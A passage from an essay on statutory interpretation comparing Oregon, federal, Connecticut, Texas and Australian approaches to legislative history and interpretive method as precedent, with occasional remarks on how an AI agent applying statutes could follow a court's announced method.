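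He also thought *PGE* contradicted itself, since a court that wanted to know what legislators intended would have no reason to ignore evidence of it just because the text looked clear. The court had taken that goal from a statute first enacted in 1864, decades before Oregon judges began to consult legislative history. Landau suggests that if the court had applied the *PGE* method to that statute, it might have found that the legislators of 1864 never meant to adopt the method.

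### The legislature objects

In 1997 the court refused to look at legislative history that, according to the lawyers offering it, supported the opposite result from the text. Landau told Gluck that this decision led the legislature to act. In 2001 the legislature amended section 174.020 of the Oregon Revised Statutes so that a party "may offer" legislative history in any case. The court may limit itself to the history the parties supply, and it gives that history whatever weight it "considers to be appropriate." The bill's sponsor, Representative Max Williams, told a committee that he wanted judges to consider history at the same level as text and context.

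For eight years the Supreme Court ignored requests to apply the amendment, and the lower courts kept following *PGE*. In 2007 the court of appeals remarked that it seemed mostly to have ignored the statute. That October the Supreme Court agreed to hear Gaines's appeal and decide whether the amended section required judges to consider history that a party presented.

Justice Linder (2009), in *State of Oregon v. Artissa Dehonda Gaines*, had to interpret a statute that might have changed the court's method of interpretation. Following *PGE* and stopping at a clear text might have broken the legislature's new rule, so for this one question she read both the text and the history. The text alone seemed to change little, since parties had always been free to present history. But the committee recordings showed that legislators wanted to remove *PGE*'s "if, but only if" barrier while letting judges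 decide how much weight to give the history.

The court therefore dropped the requirement of ambiguity. An Oregon court still begins with text and context, which carry the most weight. It then consults the legislative history a party offers if that history seems useful, even if the text seems clear. It still turns to general maxims last, and only if doubt remains. Linder kept one strict limit. If a text can have only one meaning, the court gives no weight to legislative history, even if it confirms that legislators intended something else. Landau noticed that Linder's opinion left unclear whether the statute had forced the court to change its method or the court had chosen to.

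### The same refusal, read again

Linder began with the same dictionary as the court of appeals, but thought that court had read "physical" in isolation. The statute forbids a physical interference or obstacle, which she took to mean someone or something in the government's way. On that reading, Gaines was not an obstacle just because she was not where the sergeant wanted her to be.

The state's best argument from context was that the statutes on two related crimes, resisting arrest and interfering with a peace officer, make an exception for passive resistance. The obstruction statute has none, so the state concluded that it covers passive resistance. Linder answered that the other two crimes are not limited to physical conduct and so needed the exception.

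Linder then turned to the papers of the commission that had drafted the 1971 criminal code. Part of this record helped the state, because the drafters quoted a legal annotation under which passive conduct could count as obstruction. But the annotation's examples involved leaving a barrier in place, such as a door that someone won't open. The drafters had also declined to copy a New York provision that covered obstruction by any "independently unlawful act," which she took as a sign that disobeying an order was not enough. She reversed the conviction without considering the maxims.

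The new rule about history did not affect this result, because Linder had already reached her reading from the text. The two courts disagreed at the first step, which was the same under both the old and new methods. Like Kavanaugh in *Bostock*, Linder insisted on the meaning of the whole phrase, though here the broader reading would have sent someone to jail.

### Gaines in use

Gluck found that fifteen of the first sixteen Oregon Supreme Court decisions to cite *Gaines* looked at legislative history. But Wilsey wrote in the *Oregon State Bar Bulletin* (2010) that legislative history had not overridden clear text in any decision since *Gaines*, and that outcomes had tended to follow those under *PGE*.

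Later courts have clarified how much weight to give legislative history. In *State v. Kelly* (2009), the court of appeals gave it more weight the more clearly it addressed the disputed term. In *State v. Nicholson*, the same court let an uncontradicted explanation in the record control the meaning of an ambiguous word. Judges still cite Linder's opinion in *State v. Gaines* as the source of the framework, even in disputes on unrelated subjects, such as a rule of evidence. The last step also survives. *Bundy v. NuStar GP LLC* (2023), a Willamette University note on a workers' compensation case, quotes it in its 1993 wording.

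Gluck found that the supreme courts of Wisconsin and Michigan, like Oregon's, generally treated their earlier statements about method as binding and had settled on versions of the same text-first approach. She had included them because they were badly split and their justices often argued about method in their opinions, and she had expected no consensus. Wisconsin's leading opinion is *Kalal*, from 2004. The other two states in her study were Connecticut and Texas, where legislatures tried to prescribe the method. She does not claim that the five states are typical. New York's highest court, for instance, will look at legislative history even when a statute's text is clear.

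### What an agent can use

Suppose an AI agent had been running the power company's payroll before the sick leave dispute reached a court, and its developers had told it to follow the *PGE* steps. It would have read the parental leave section, then the related sections, then the committee records if it still had doubts. Its supervisor could compare a log of those steps with the sequence the court published and see, for example, that the agent had used a policy canon before reading a related statute. The supervisor could check much less if the agent had only been told to "be a textualist."

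In a state like Oregon, committing to a method is also nearly the same policy as tracking the court, because the agent can commit to the method the court has announced. Wilsey thought lawyers should predict courts this way. He considered it more reliable than comparing the facts of earlier cases, because words have a limited number of possible meanings while facts can vary endlessly. *Gaines* is a problem for his view, because three appellate judges applied the official method to a short phrase and the Supreme Court still reversed them. In a 2007 case, the justices agreed on the method but split over whether city boundaries "surrounded" a piece of land.

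The procedure also relies on opposing parties to supply legislative history, but an agent working for one user has no opponent. In Gaines, the court went beyond what Gaines's lawyers supplied and reviewed the audio recordings of every committee hearing on the 2001 bill. An agent would need its own rule about how far to search. Between 2001 and 2009, it would also have needed to know whether to follow the legislature or the courts, because the code let parties offer legislative history but the courts refused to read it unless the text was unclear.

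Oregon's courts never defined when a text is clear, which is the largest gap in their method. Under *PGE*, a court went past the first step only if the legislature's intent was still unclear, but the court did not explain how plausible a second reading had to be to make it unclear. In 1996 one justice dissented because he thought the majority had found an ambiguity where there was none. *Gaines* made the question matter less by letting courts consider legislative history whether or not the text is clear, but judges still have to answer it before they can disregard contrary history or turn to the maxims.

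As in *Bostock*, telling the agent to consult a person about ambiguous statutes would have done little good, because neither *Gaines* court called the phrase ambiguous. The developers could instead have the agent treat a text as ambiguous when careful readers with the same materials disagree about it. Gaines's case would meet that test, but only because two courts had disagreed. An agent asked about her refusal in 2004 would have had to predict that disagreement.

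## The US Supreme Court: no binding method

Unlike Oregon's Supreme Court, the US Supreme Court has never treated a general method of interpreting statutes as precedent, although it is unusually reluctant to overrule its past interpretations of particular statutes.

Under stare decisis, a court keeps an earlier ruling it now thinks wrong unless it has some further reason to drop it. In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015), the Court kept an old reading of the patent laws and explained that stare decisis "carries enhanced force" when the earlier decision interpreted a statute. Congress can amend a statute if it dislikes the Court's reading, whereas undoing a constitutional ruling usually takes a constitutional amendment or a change of mind by the Court. Kozel (2019) points out in *Statutory Interpretation, Administrative Deference, and the Law of Stare Decisis* that the method behind a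 reading gets no such protection. A textualist justice should normally accept a purposivist predecessor's reading of a statute but may read the next statute as a textualist.

The same split between result and method appears in constitutional cases. Oldfather (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and Constitutional Interpretation*, imagines a future Court that dislikes *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 decision on the right to bear arms. Its justices would have to consider whether to keep the right that *Heller* recognized, but nobody would expect them to keep Scalia's historical analysis.

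### Chevron and the best reading

A rule about when to defer to government agencies is broader than a reading of one statute but narrower than a general method of interpretation. The Court adopted the best-known rule of this kind in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which concerned whether the Environmental Protection Agency could treat a whole industrial plant as a single "stationary source" of pollution under the Clean Air Act. A judge applying *Chevron* first asked whether Congress had spoken directly to the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable answer from the agency, even if she would have read the statute differently.

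*Chevron* was a rule of method because it required judges to treat ambiguity in any statute an agency administers as a gap that Congress had left for the agency to fill. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, more than 18,000 federal court opinions cited the decision.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Fishing businesses had objected to paying for the observers a federal agency required on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts must use their independent judgment and may not defer to an agency simply because a statute is ambiguous. An agency's view can still inform a court, especially about facts within the agency's expertise.

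The justices could have discarded *Chevron* by declaring that rules of method have no force as precedent. Justice Thomas had raised that possibility in 2015, and Kozel defended it for deference rules in 2019. Roberts instead applied the ordinary tests for overruling a precedent and, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), found *Chevron* unworkable in practice. He objected, among other things, that judges had never agreed on what makes a statute ambiguous, a question Oregon's method also leaves open. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought *Chevron* deserved the strongest form of stare decisis because Congress could have abolished the rule at any time and many people had relied on it. Both sides therefore assumed that a rule of method can have some force as precedent, but disagreed about how much.

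Roberts wrote that statutory stare decisis still protects earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself. A litigant who wants to overturn one needs a better reason than the Court's reliance on *Chevron*. An AI agent working with federal statutes therefore has to follow some readings that judges reached by a method they may no longer use, and it cannot apply that method to new questions.

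In *Loper Bright*, Roberts told judges to answer new questions by finding the statute's best reading with every tool they have. He wrote that each statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, which is hard to reconcile with dynamic interpretation. But he did not say what makes one reading better than another, or which tool prevails when two conflict. A textualist and a purposivist can therefore still call different readings best, though neither may now hand the question to an agency.

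### Two words in a tariff case

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court had to find the best reading of the phrase "regulate ... importation" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Act gives the president this power, among others, to respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after he declares a national emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and on February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

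Roberts wrote the main opinion. Five justices joined the part on the text, in which he noted that the government's case depended on two words with sixteen others between them. He gave several reasons why "regulate" does not include taxing:

- Many statutes let officials regulate something, yet the government could not find one in which that power includes taxation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it.
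- When Congress does delegate tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits, such as a 15% cap or a 150-day limit.
- The same verb applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make the Act partly unconstitutional.
- No president had used the Act for tariffs in almost half a century.

Kavanaugh's dissent, joined by Thomas and Alito, also relied mainly on text and history. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and a federal appeals court upheld it under an older statute with the same phrase. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a power to "adjust the imports" covered fees on foreign oil. Congress reused the older statute's phrase in 1977, so Kavanaugh thought its members and the public would have understood it to include tariffs.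 He also found the majority's result odd, because it lets a president block every import from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

Roberts answered that a single decision by a specialized appeals court had not given the phrase a settled meaning, and that a tariff differs in kind from an embargo because it raises revenue. The second answer is stronger, and Kagan added support for it. She noted that the provision's nine verbs and eleven objects combine to authorize 99 actions, and that none of the 98 not in dispute involves raising revenue. The one-dollar tariff is still a good objection on purposivist grounds, since a president who wants to put pressure on a foreign government might reasonably prefer a small tariff to an embargo.

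No one could have predicted a justice's vote just from knowing that he was a textualist. Both sides relied on the same dictionary definition of "regulate." Roberts and Gorsuch were on one side and Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh on the other, as they had been in *Bostock*.

The justices also disagreed about legislative history. Justice Jackson consulted four committee reports, two from 1941, when Congress first used the phrase, and two from 1977. They described a power to freeze or control foreign property and did not mention taxing. She asked why it should matter which interpretation the justices think is "best" when Congress has already explained itself. Kagan cited the two 1977 reports in a footnote as further proof. Kavanaugh refused to use committee reports to establish what the statute means. Roberts rejected one of the government's arguments partly because it relied on a chain of inferences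 from "scant legislative history," but he did not say whether better history would have counted.

### One doctrine, several accounts

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, in an argument that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Under this doctrine, the executive must point to "clear congressional authorization" when it claims an extraordinary power over matters of great economic or political importance. The Court had used it to block a nationwide vaccine mandate for workers and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. Every justice in this case took a position on the doctrine, but no five agreed on what it is and whether it applied.

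| Justices | Does the Act authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | Applies; reflects the separation of powers and a practical view of what Congress would intend |
| Gorsuch | No | Applies; protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring a clear statement |
| Barrett | No | Applies; part of reading a text in context |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, since ordinary interpretation gives the answer |
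| Kavanaugh, Alito | Yes | A real constraint, but Congress was clear, and the doctrine does not reach foreign affairs |
| Thomas | Yes | Joined Kavanaugh; also thinks Congress may delegate tariff power freely |

Gorsuch and Barrett both joined Roberts in full, then wrote separately to argue with each other. Barrett had earlier given the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, most people would think she had gone beyond her instructions, and Barrett attributed this to common sense about how people communicate. Gorsuch replied that roller coasters plainly are fun, and that the instruction seems narrower only because we expect someone acting for another person to get clear permission before doing anything drastic. If the mother had said the same thing to the father,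 the trip might be fine.

Gorsuch argued that the doctrine comes from a principle outside the statute's words. He traced that principle to old cases on corporations and agents. In one from 1786, an English court stopped a cutlers' company from seizing badly made forks because Parliament had not expressly given it the power. Barrett answered that a reasonable reader already knows such conventions and knows that the Constitution assigns lawmaking to Congress, so both help show what a statute most naturally means. She objected to any rule that makes judges give up the most natural reading to keep power with Congress.

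The difference matters when the best reading of a statute grants a major power without granting it clearly. Gorsuch would deny the power. Barrett would probably allow it, though she would read the statute expecting Congress to make big decisions itself. Kagan, who thinks the Court has used the doctrine to override the best reading, would also allow it. Kavanaugh would deny it in a domestic case and allow it in foreign affairs. None of them faced that situation here, because the six in the majority also read the text as not authorizing the tariffs, and Kavanaugh thought the authorization was clear.

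Gorsuch and Kavanaugh largely agreed on four clues to whether Congress has spoken clearly, such as whether the executive has found a new power in an old statute. But Kavanaugh thought all four favored the president, and Gorsuch thought three went against him.

Gorsuch also accused Kagan of inconsistency. In earlier dissents she had read broad grants of power generously, including one about "safe and healthful working conditions" that she thought covered the vaccine mandate, but now she read "regulate" narrowly. Kagan replied that she had used the same method every time, looking at the words, the rest of the statute and how Congress usually delegates, and that Congress delegates differently in different statutes. Her reply is fair, but her method leaves so much to judgment that it gives outsiders little help in predicting the next case.

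The law firm Dorsey describes Roberts's section on the major questions doctrine as "non-precedential" because only three justices supported it. Majorities had already required clear authorization in cases such as *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), so lower courts must still apply that requirement. *Learning Resources* does not settle whether the requirement is a special rule or part of ordinary reading.

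### Should a method bind later judges?

Scalia once called it "sort of an embarrassment" that the justices disagree about what they are doing when they interpret the Constitution. Sydney Foster, in *Should Courts Give Stare Decisis Effect to Statutory Interpretation Methodology?* (2008), and Gluck, in her study of state courts, favor settling the matter at least for statutes, by treating method as precedent. The usual reasons for following precedent seem to apply to method too. If the method were settled, lawyers wouldn't have to argue about it in every case and would know what evidence to gather, and the law wouldn't change whenever a new justice arrived. Legislators would also know how judges would read their statutes.

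Kozel accepts these reasons for deferring to earlier readings of particular statutes but thinks they fail for general methods. A justice who defers to a method gives way on every statute she will ever read, including those no court has considered, rather than on a single provision. He thinks this is "asking too much." Judges in Oregon accepted it, and Kozel acknowledges that some states appear to treat method as precedent. These examples show that the practice is possible, but they don't resolve his concern about how much independence a justice should keep. Supporters can reply that a precedent on method would be only a presumption, like any other precedent, and that a later court could overrule it, as the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*.

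In 1989, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor declined to join a footnote in which Scalia prescribed a way of using history in constitutional cases, because she did not want to "foreclose the unanticipated." Robert Bork, a judge and originalist scholar, replied that another name for choosing a single mode of analysis in advance is "the rule of law." His argument is strongest when the method is reasonably good, because judges who consistently apply a bad method will repeat its mistakes across many statutes.

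Oldfather, who writes about the Constitution, has a more technical objection. To follow precedent, judges must decide which cases are alike, and for a general method the natural test is the type of document. All constitutional cases would then count as alike, however little else they had in common. But he notes that judges apply fairly settled methods to contracts and wills, which also vary a great deal. Statutes are thousands of separate documents, so in this respect they are more like contracts than like a single constitution. Oldfather also accepts that narrower rules can last, but his example was *Chevron*, which the Court overruled ten years later.

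He also doubts that precedent can settle a question on which judges openly disagree. He argues that it works where agreement is forming or dissolving, and the justices are nowhere near agreement on method. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Michigan, which Gluck studied, are counterexamples because both were once divided. But the fate of *Chevron* supports him, because forty years of precedent did not protect the rule once most of the justices had turned against it.

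Evan Criddle and Glen Staszewski, in *Against Methodological Stare Decisis* (2014), start from the idea that courts are agents of Congress and so should read statutes as Congress expects them to. They argue that we know too little about those expectations to single out one method, and that the expectations have probably changed over time, so a method that suits statutes from 1930 might misread those from 1990. Gluck's side can answer that a fixed method helps future legislators, whatever their predecessors expected, because they can draft with it in mind. But that doesn't help with the statutes already in force, which are most of what courts and agents will read for a long time.

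William Baude and Stephen Sachs argue in *The Law of Interpretation* (2017) that some rules for reading legal texts are part of the law, much like the unwritten rules of the common law. A judge who ignored such a rule would be making a legal mistake, even if the Supreme Court had never adopted it in a holding. An agent could then research which method the law requires, but judges would still have to agree on which rules have that status. Gorsuch cites cases about cutlers and agents to try to prove that one such rule exists. Barrett read the same material as evidence of a convention that informs meaning, but she would not let it override the most natural reading.

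Together, the objections are much stronger against binding every judge to textualism or purposivism than against binding them to a narrower rule, such as one that bars using legislative history to contradict clear text. Judges on Oregon's court could follow the same order of steps without sharing a theory of interpretation.

### What lower federal courts follow

Kozel confines his argument to the Supreme Court's treatment of its own precedents. Lower federal courts, by contrast, must follow the Supreme Court whether or not they agree with it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), Roberts noted that the justices had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, while lower courts had kept applying it because they had to.

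The 18,000 citations to *Chevron* show how far a rule of method can spread through the lower courts, though a citation does not show that the rule changed the outcome. *Chevron*'s reach also depended on its form, because it had two steps that a lower court could apply and an appeals court could check. The Supreme Court has given no comparable instruction about legislative history or purpose, so lower-court judges have more freedom there. Kozel mentions that they sometimes defer even to remarks in Supreme Court opinions that were not needed for the decision. But federal appeals judges described their approach in the survey as a deliberate mixture, which suggests that they do not all take a single method from those remarks.

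Law professor Aaron-Andrew Bruhl has studied this question most directly. His manuscript *What Would It Mean to Have Methodological Precedent (And Do We Already Have It)?*, which Kozel cites, raises the possibility that federal courts already follow some precedents on method. In a 2018 study, *Statutory Interpretation and the Rest of the Iceberg*, he found that the Supreme Court and the lower federal courts differ in their interpretive practices. The justices' opinions are therefore an unreliable guide to how the lower courts, which decide nearly all cases, will interpret a statute.

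The tariff litigation is a small example. Judges on the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases, split three ways over the same statute and the same Supreme Court precedents, including the recent ones on major questions. The majority ruled against the tariffs because they were unlimited in scope, amount and duration. Four judges in the majority would have gone further and held that the Act authorizes no tariffs at all. Another four dissented in an opinion by Judge Richard Taranto, whose reasoning Kavanaugh later praised and followed.

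### The method of which judges?

If a developer tells an agent to use "the prevailing method of the court," in federal law that could mean the few rules of method that every judge must follow, such as the rule against deferring to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. An agent can look these rules up, but they don't resolve most questions of interpretation.

It could also mean the practices that judges share. All nine justices in *Learning Resources* considered the Act's words, and both sides drew on dictionaries, neighboring provisions and other statutes. An agent that ignored these would interpret statutes differently from every federal court. But judges rank these practices differently, and that disagreement divided the Court over the phrase "regulate ... importation."

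A third possibility is the method that most of the court's judges prefer. But federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three, and when parties decide how to act, they do not know which judges would hear their case. If seven of a court's twelve judges refuse to consult legislative history and the other five consult it, the seven would have a majority on 140 of the 220 possible panels. With panels drawn at random, their method would prevail in only about 64% of cases. The full court can rehear a case to remove such differences, but it rarely does.

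The agent acts before any judges have been assigned, and usually no one will sue. If an earlier decision interprets the provision, the agent can follow that decision without choosing a method. Otherwise it has to consider the range of judges who might hear a case and roughly estimate how many would read the statute each way.

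## Connecticut, Texas and Australia: legislatures that prescribe the method

A legislature could enact a method for all judges to follow, so that an agent would not have to guess which judges it will get. Every US state legislature has enacted some rules for reading statutes, though many are minor, such as the rule that plural words include the singular. Connecticut and Texas, like Oregon in 2001, also enacted rules on the contested question of when judges may look beyond the text. Connecticut's legislature restricted judges who wanted to look further, while Texas's gave permission to judges who did not want to. Judges in both states largely kept to their own approach. Australia's Parliament enacted rules on the same subject and met much less resistance.

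### A death penalty case

In December 1998 a man named Courchesne stabbed Demetris Rodgers to death. She was pregnant, and doctors delivered her daughter Antonia, who lived for forty-two days. At the time, Connecticut allowed the death penalty for the "murder of two or more persons" in a single transaction if prosecutors also proved an aggravating factor, such as that the defendant "committed the offense in an especially heinous, cruel or depraved manner." The state's supreme court had to decide whether prosecutors must prove such cruelty toward both victims or only one.

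Justice Borden conceded in *State v. Courchesne* (2003) that the wording favored the defendant. "The offense" most naturally means the crime of conviction, which was the murder of two people. But he ruled for the state because of the law's history. Since 1973 the list of capital crimes had included murder during a kidnapping, and Borden saw no reason to think that both the kidnapping and the murder had to be especially cruel. In 1980 the legislature added double murder to the list and did not change the aggravating factor. If one cruel felony was enough for someone who kidnapped and killed one victim, requiring two cruel murders for someone who killed two people would protect the worse offender.

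Borden and four colleagues then used the case to abandon the plain meaning rule, which Connecticut judges had sometimes applied and sometimes ignored for a century. Under that rule, a court that finds a text plain and unambiguous may not look at other evidence, even to confirm its reading, unless the result is absurd or unworkable. The five judges instead told courts to consider a statute's words, history, purpose and related law in every case.

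Borden thought the rule contradicted itself, because a judge who rejects an absurd result reasons that the legislature could not have intended it, and so has already looked beyond the words. He also complained that the search for ambiguity had led his own court into strange distinctions, such as one between clear and "absolutely clear" language. In place of the rule, he described a sliding scale on which a stronger textual meaning takes stronger evidence from outside the text to overcome. He admitted that the scale is easier to state than to apply.

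Justice Zarella, dissenting with Chief Justice Sullivan in *State v. Courchesne*, called the majority opinion "nothing short of breathtaking" and objected that it dropped both the plain meaning rule and the rule of lenity in a death penalty case. Borden replied that lenity applies only if a reasonable doubt remains after a court has considered everything, and that he had none left. Zarella's point about lenity is still serious, because a method that admits more evidence will often leave less doubt. The choice of method therefore also reduced the protection lenity gave the defendant.

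The court may not have needed the new method to reach its result. Borden called the defendant's reading "bizarre," and the old rule already had an exception for absurd results. Horton and Bartschi concluded in *2003 Connecticut Appellate Review* that the new approach applied everywhere, because the court had announced it in a death penalty case where it helped the state.

The dissenters in *Courchesne* did not consider themselves bound by the majority's method. They called principles of interpretation "judicial philosophy," according to Gluck, whereas Oregon's dissenters had accepted their court's method as precedent. Later that year, in *Mandell v. Gavin*, a real estate tax case, Chief Justice Sullivan agreed with the result but wrote separately to oppose *Courchesne* again.

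### The legislature's reply

Within two weeks of the decision, legislators introduced a bill to override it, and by June 2003 they had enacted section 1-2z of the General Statutes. The section requires judges to begin with the text and its relationship to other statutes. If the meaning is then "plain and unambiguous" and the results are not "absurd or unworkable," then "extratextual evidence of the meaning of the statute shall not be considered."

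In *The Triumph of Dubious Distinctions* (2003), the law firm Halloran Sage wrote that *Courchesne* put Connecticut on the same side as only Texas and Alaska, against the federal courts and the other 47 states. Borden had cited the same two states, but for Texas he had relied on the state's code, which Gluck notes Texas courts were not consistently following.

The Connecticut court first applied section 1-2z eight months after the section took effect. By early 2010 it had cited *Courchesne* with approval in more than fifty cases, and it still used the *Courchesne* approach whenever it found a text ambiguous. Gluck counted 38 cases from 2008 in which the court considered whether section 1-2z applied. In 27 of them (71%), it found the text ambiguous and looked at other evidence. In some cases the justices set the section aside because neither party had claimed the text was plain.

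In 2007 the court held that the word "text" in section 1-2z was ambiguous, and consulted that section's own legislative history to interpret it. In the section's first five years, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut never cited it when applying state law in disputes between citizens of different states, and federal trial judges cited it in only three such cases.

The legislature forbade judges to look past a plain text, but the 71% shows that judges still decided which texts were plain. The figure doesn't mean that most Connecticut statutes are ambiguous, since a high court mostly hears disputed ones.

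### Plain, ambiguous, absurd

According to the notes on court decisions that the Connecticut General Assembly publishes with the official text of its statutes, a statute is ambiguous if, read in context, it has more than one reasonable interpretation. A judge therefore has to ask whether a second reading is reasonable, even if she thinks the first is better. Under later decisions, the second reading need not be strong or likely to succeed.

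This is a more useful test than Oregon courts had under *PGE*, but judges still apply it differently. In *Cohen v. Rossi* (2023), Ecker described a case about absentee ballots in which a statute required the "municipal clerk" to collect ballots from drop boxes. In one town three people had collected them for the clerk, and only one was an assistant clerk. Justice McDonald, for a plurality, found it plain and unambiguous that the clerk could send someone else. Justice D'Auria found it equally plain that only the clerk could go, or an assistant clerk when the law allowed one to act in the clerk's place.

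Ecker thought both readings were reasonable, which made the statute ambiguous and allowed him to consult the legislative history. In 2021 the legislature had deleted a reference to the "clerk's designee," which, on the text alone, suggests that designees may no longer collect ballots. But the deleted passage also required a police escort, and the hearings showed that legislators wanted to remove the escort and make the drop boxes permanent. The official in charge of elections had told a committee that clerks could send someone from their office. Ecker therefore agreed with the plurality's result, but not with its view that the statute's meaning was plain.

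He was right about the test, because two careful readers had already disagreed. His opinion also shows how much section 1-2z can exclude. The best evidence about the deletion was in a committee transcript, and a judge could not have consulted it under either of his colleagues' readings.

Courts have also had to decide what counts as absurd or unworkable. One court looked beyond the text of a tax credit statute because a literal reading taxed people twice and made it mathematically impossible for anyone to recover the credit. That is close to a drafting error, which even Scalia would correct. *Rivers v. New Britain* (2008) is a looser example. According to *Recent Connecticut Cases*, a lower-court judge had called the statute in that case unworkable when the neighboring landowner was the state. The supreme court also looked past the text, reasoning that a literal reading would thwart an important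 public safety feature of the law. If a result can be "absurd" because it defeats a statute's purpose, judges can again consider much of what the legislature had told them to leave out.

Borden, concurring in *Kinsey v. Pacific Employers Ins. Co.* (2006), complained that judges sometimes had to hunt for ambiguity to reach the right answer. An employer had chosen reduced insurance coverage for its vehicles on a form with a heading in eight-point type, although the statute required twelve-point type. The court excused the error because the rule was meant to protect individual consumers. It could consider that purpose only because it found the statute ambiguous, since the mandatory warning mentioned "your family" and advised the reader to consult an insurance agent. Borden called this "a slender reed of ambiguity" and argued that without those phrases the court would have had to decide the same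 question the other way.

He also thought the section might violate the separation of powers. In another *Kinsey* concurrence, Zarella answered that neither party had challenged the section and the court did not need to resolve the issue to decide the case. According to *2012 Connecticut Appellate Review*, written by lawyers for the winning side, the court avoided the issue again in *Francis* in January 2012 by finding the statute ambiguous. Seven months later, in *State v. Ramos*, it held that a three-year deadline for a defendant's motion was plain and refused to look at history that arguably pointed the other way. Justice Palmer followed the rule but wrote separately to point out the problem.

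Section 1-2z therefore constrains some cases. In *Greenwich Retail, LLC v. Greenwich* (2025), the Connecticut Appellate Court interpreted a law under which tax assessors "provided" a form to property owners. It held that the word plainly means making the form available, so owners need not receive it. The state supreme court has also ruled that ambiguity doesn't give legislative history the same weight as the text. When the words are ambiguous but support one reading more than the history supports another, and the history is only general, judges must follow the words. This rule is much closer to Borden's sliding scale than the 2003 dispute would suggest.

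### Texas: permission the courts declined

Section 311.023 of the Texas Government Code, by contrast, lets a court consider legislative history, the object of a statute and the consequences of a reading "whether or not the statute is considered ambiguous on its face." A separate section for civil statutes requires courts to consider at all times "the old law, the evil, and the remedy."

Texas has two highest courts. The Court of Criminal Appeals held in *Boykin v. State* (1991) that it would consider legislative history only if a text is ambiguous or its literal meaning is absurd. It reasoned that legislators adopt only the text, and it added that statutes directing how judges think about interpretation violate the separation of powers. Gluck found that the Texas Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, often cited section 311.023, noted that the section allowed it to look at the history,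 and then declined to do so because the text was clear. In one opinion it said it would not "rummage around in legislative minutiae." It did sometimes use the history.

The civil court's practice is easier to defend than the criminal court's. The code's "may" leaves a judge free to decline to consider history in any given case, but it is harder to reconcile with a fixed rule against doing so unless the text is ambiguous. When the parties proposed opposite readings, some lower-court judges declared the statute ambiguous, which let them follow both the code and *Boykin*. The federal appeals court that covers Texas generally followed the state's judges and ignored the code.

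Courts in both states resisted a rule that their own theories of interpretation gave them reason to follow. Texas's criminal judges hold that enacted text is the law, and section 311.023 is enacted text. The majority on Connecticut's court looked for what legislators intended, and in 2003 legislators left little doubt about how they intended judges to interpret statutes. The Texas court can reply that the state constitution outranks any statute. The Connecticut court never gave that answer because it repeatedly avoided deciding the constitutional question.

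### Australia: the reading that best serves the purpose

Australia's Parliament added section 15AA to the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 in 1981 and reworded it in 2011. Judges must now prefer "the interpretation that would best achieve the purpose or object of the Act," even if the Act does not state its purpose. The earlier version required them only to prefer a reading that promoted the purpose over one that did not, so it gave no guidance when both readings promoted it.

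Section 15AB, added in 1984, governs material outside the Act, such as a minister's speech introducing a bill or a law reform report. A court may use this material to confirm the ordinary meaning, but may use it to determine the meaning only if the provision is ambiguous or obscure, or if its ordinary meaning is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. Judges must also consider that people should be able to rely on the ordinary meaning, and that searching for more evidence can prolong a case for no good reason. Section 15AB is looser than section 1-2z, under which a Connecticut judge may not open the history of a plain statute even to check her reading. But it puts a judge in an odd position if a speech she opened to confirm her reading contradicts it, since she may then rely on the speech only if one of the other conditions is met.

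Australian judges have largely accepted these sections but set limits on them. In *Re Bolton; Ex parte Beane* (1987), the High Court, the country's highest, considered the arrest of an American deserter. The minister's speech clearly supported the government's power to hold him, but the justices ruled that a minister's words cannot replace the text of the law, especially where a person's liberty is at stake. In *Carr v Western Australia* (2007), Chief Justice Murray Gleeson warned that a statute rarely pursues one purpose without limit. He observed that the general purpose of an income tax act is to raise revenue, but that nobody thinks section 15AA therefore requires judges to read every tax provision in the government's favor.

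Gleeson's example shows a gap in section 15AA. The section requires a judge to serve the purpose but doesn't specify how generally to describe that purpose, and a provision that limits a tax has a purpose too. An agent told to follow section 15AA would have to make the same choice about the level of generality that divided Gorsuch and Alito in *Bostock*.

The High Court also went beyond the code in *CIC Insurance v Bankstown Football Club* (1997), which held that judges should consider a statute's context, including the problem it was meant to remedy, from the start, even if they have found no ambiguity. The court based this on judge-made law, not on section 15AB. So an agent that treated section 15AB as a complete list of what courts may read would be stricter than the courts. Parliament's rules probably caused less friction than Connecticut's because they mostly gave judges a direction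 they were willing to follow and a permission they didn't have to use.

### Fifty codes and a federal proposal

Jacob Scott made the first attempt to catalogue the rules of interpretation that state legislatures have enacted, in *Codified Canons and the Common Law of Interpretation* (2010), and found such rules in all fifty states. His catalogue does not examine whether courts obeyed them, so an agent could not use it as a guide to practice. For example, Zachary Price, a legal scholar whom Gluck cites, listed six states, including Texas and Arizona, where courts went on applying the rule of lenity despite statutes forbidding it.

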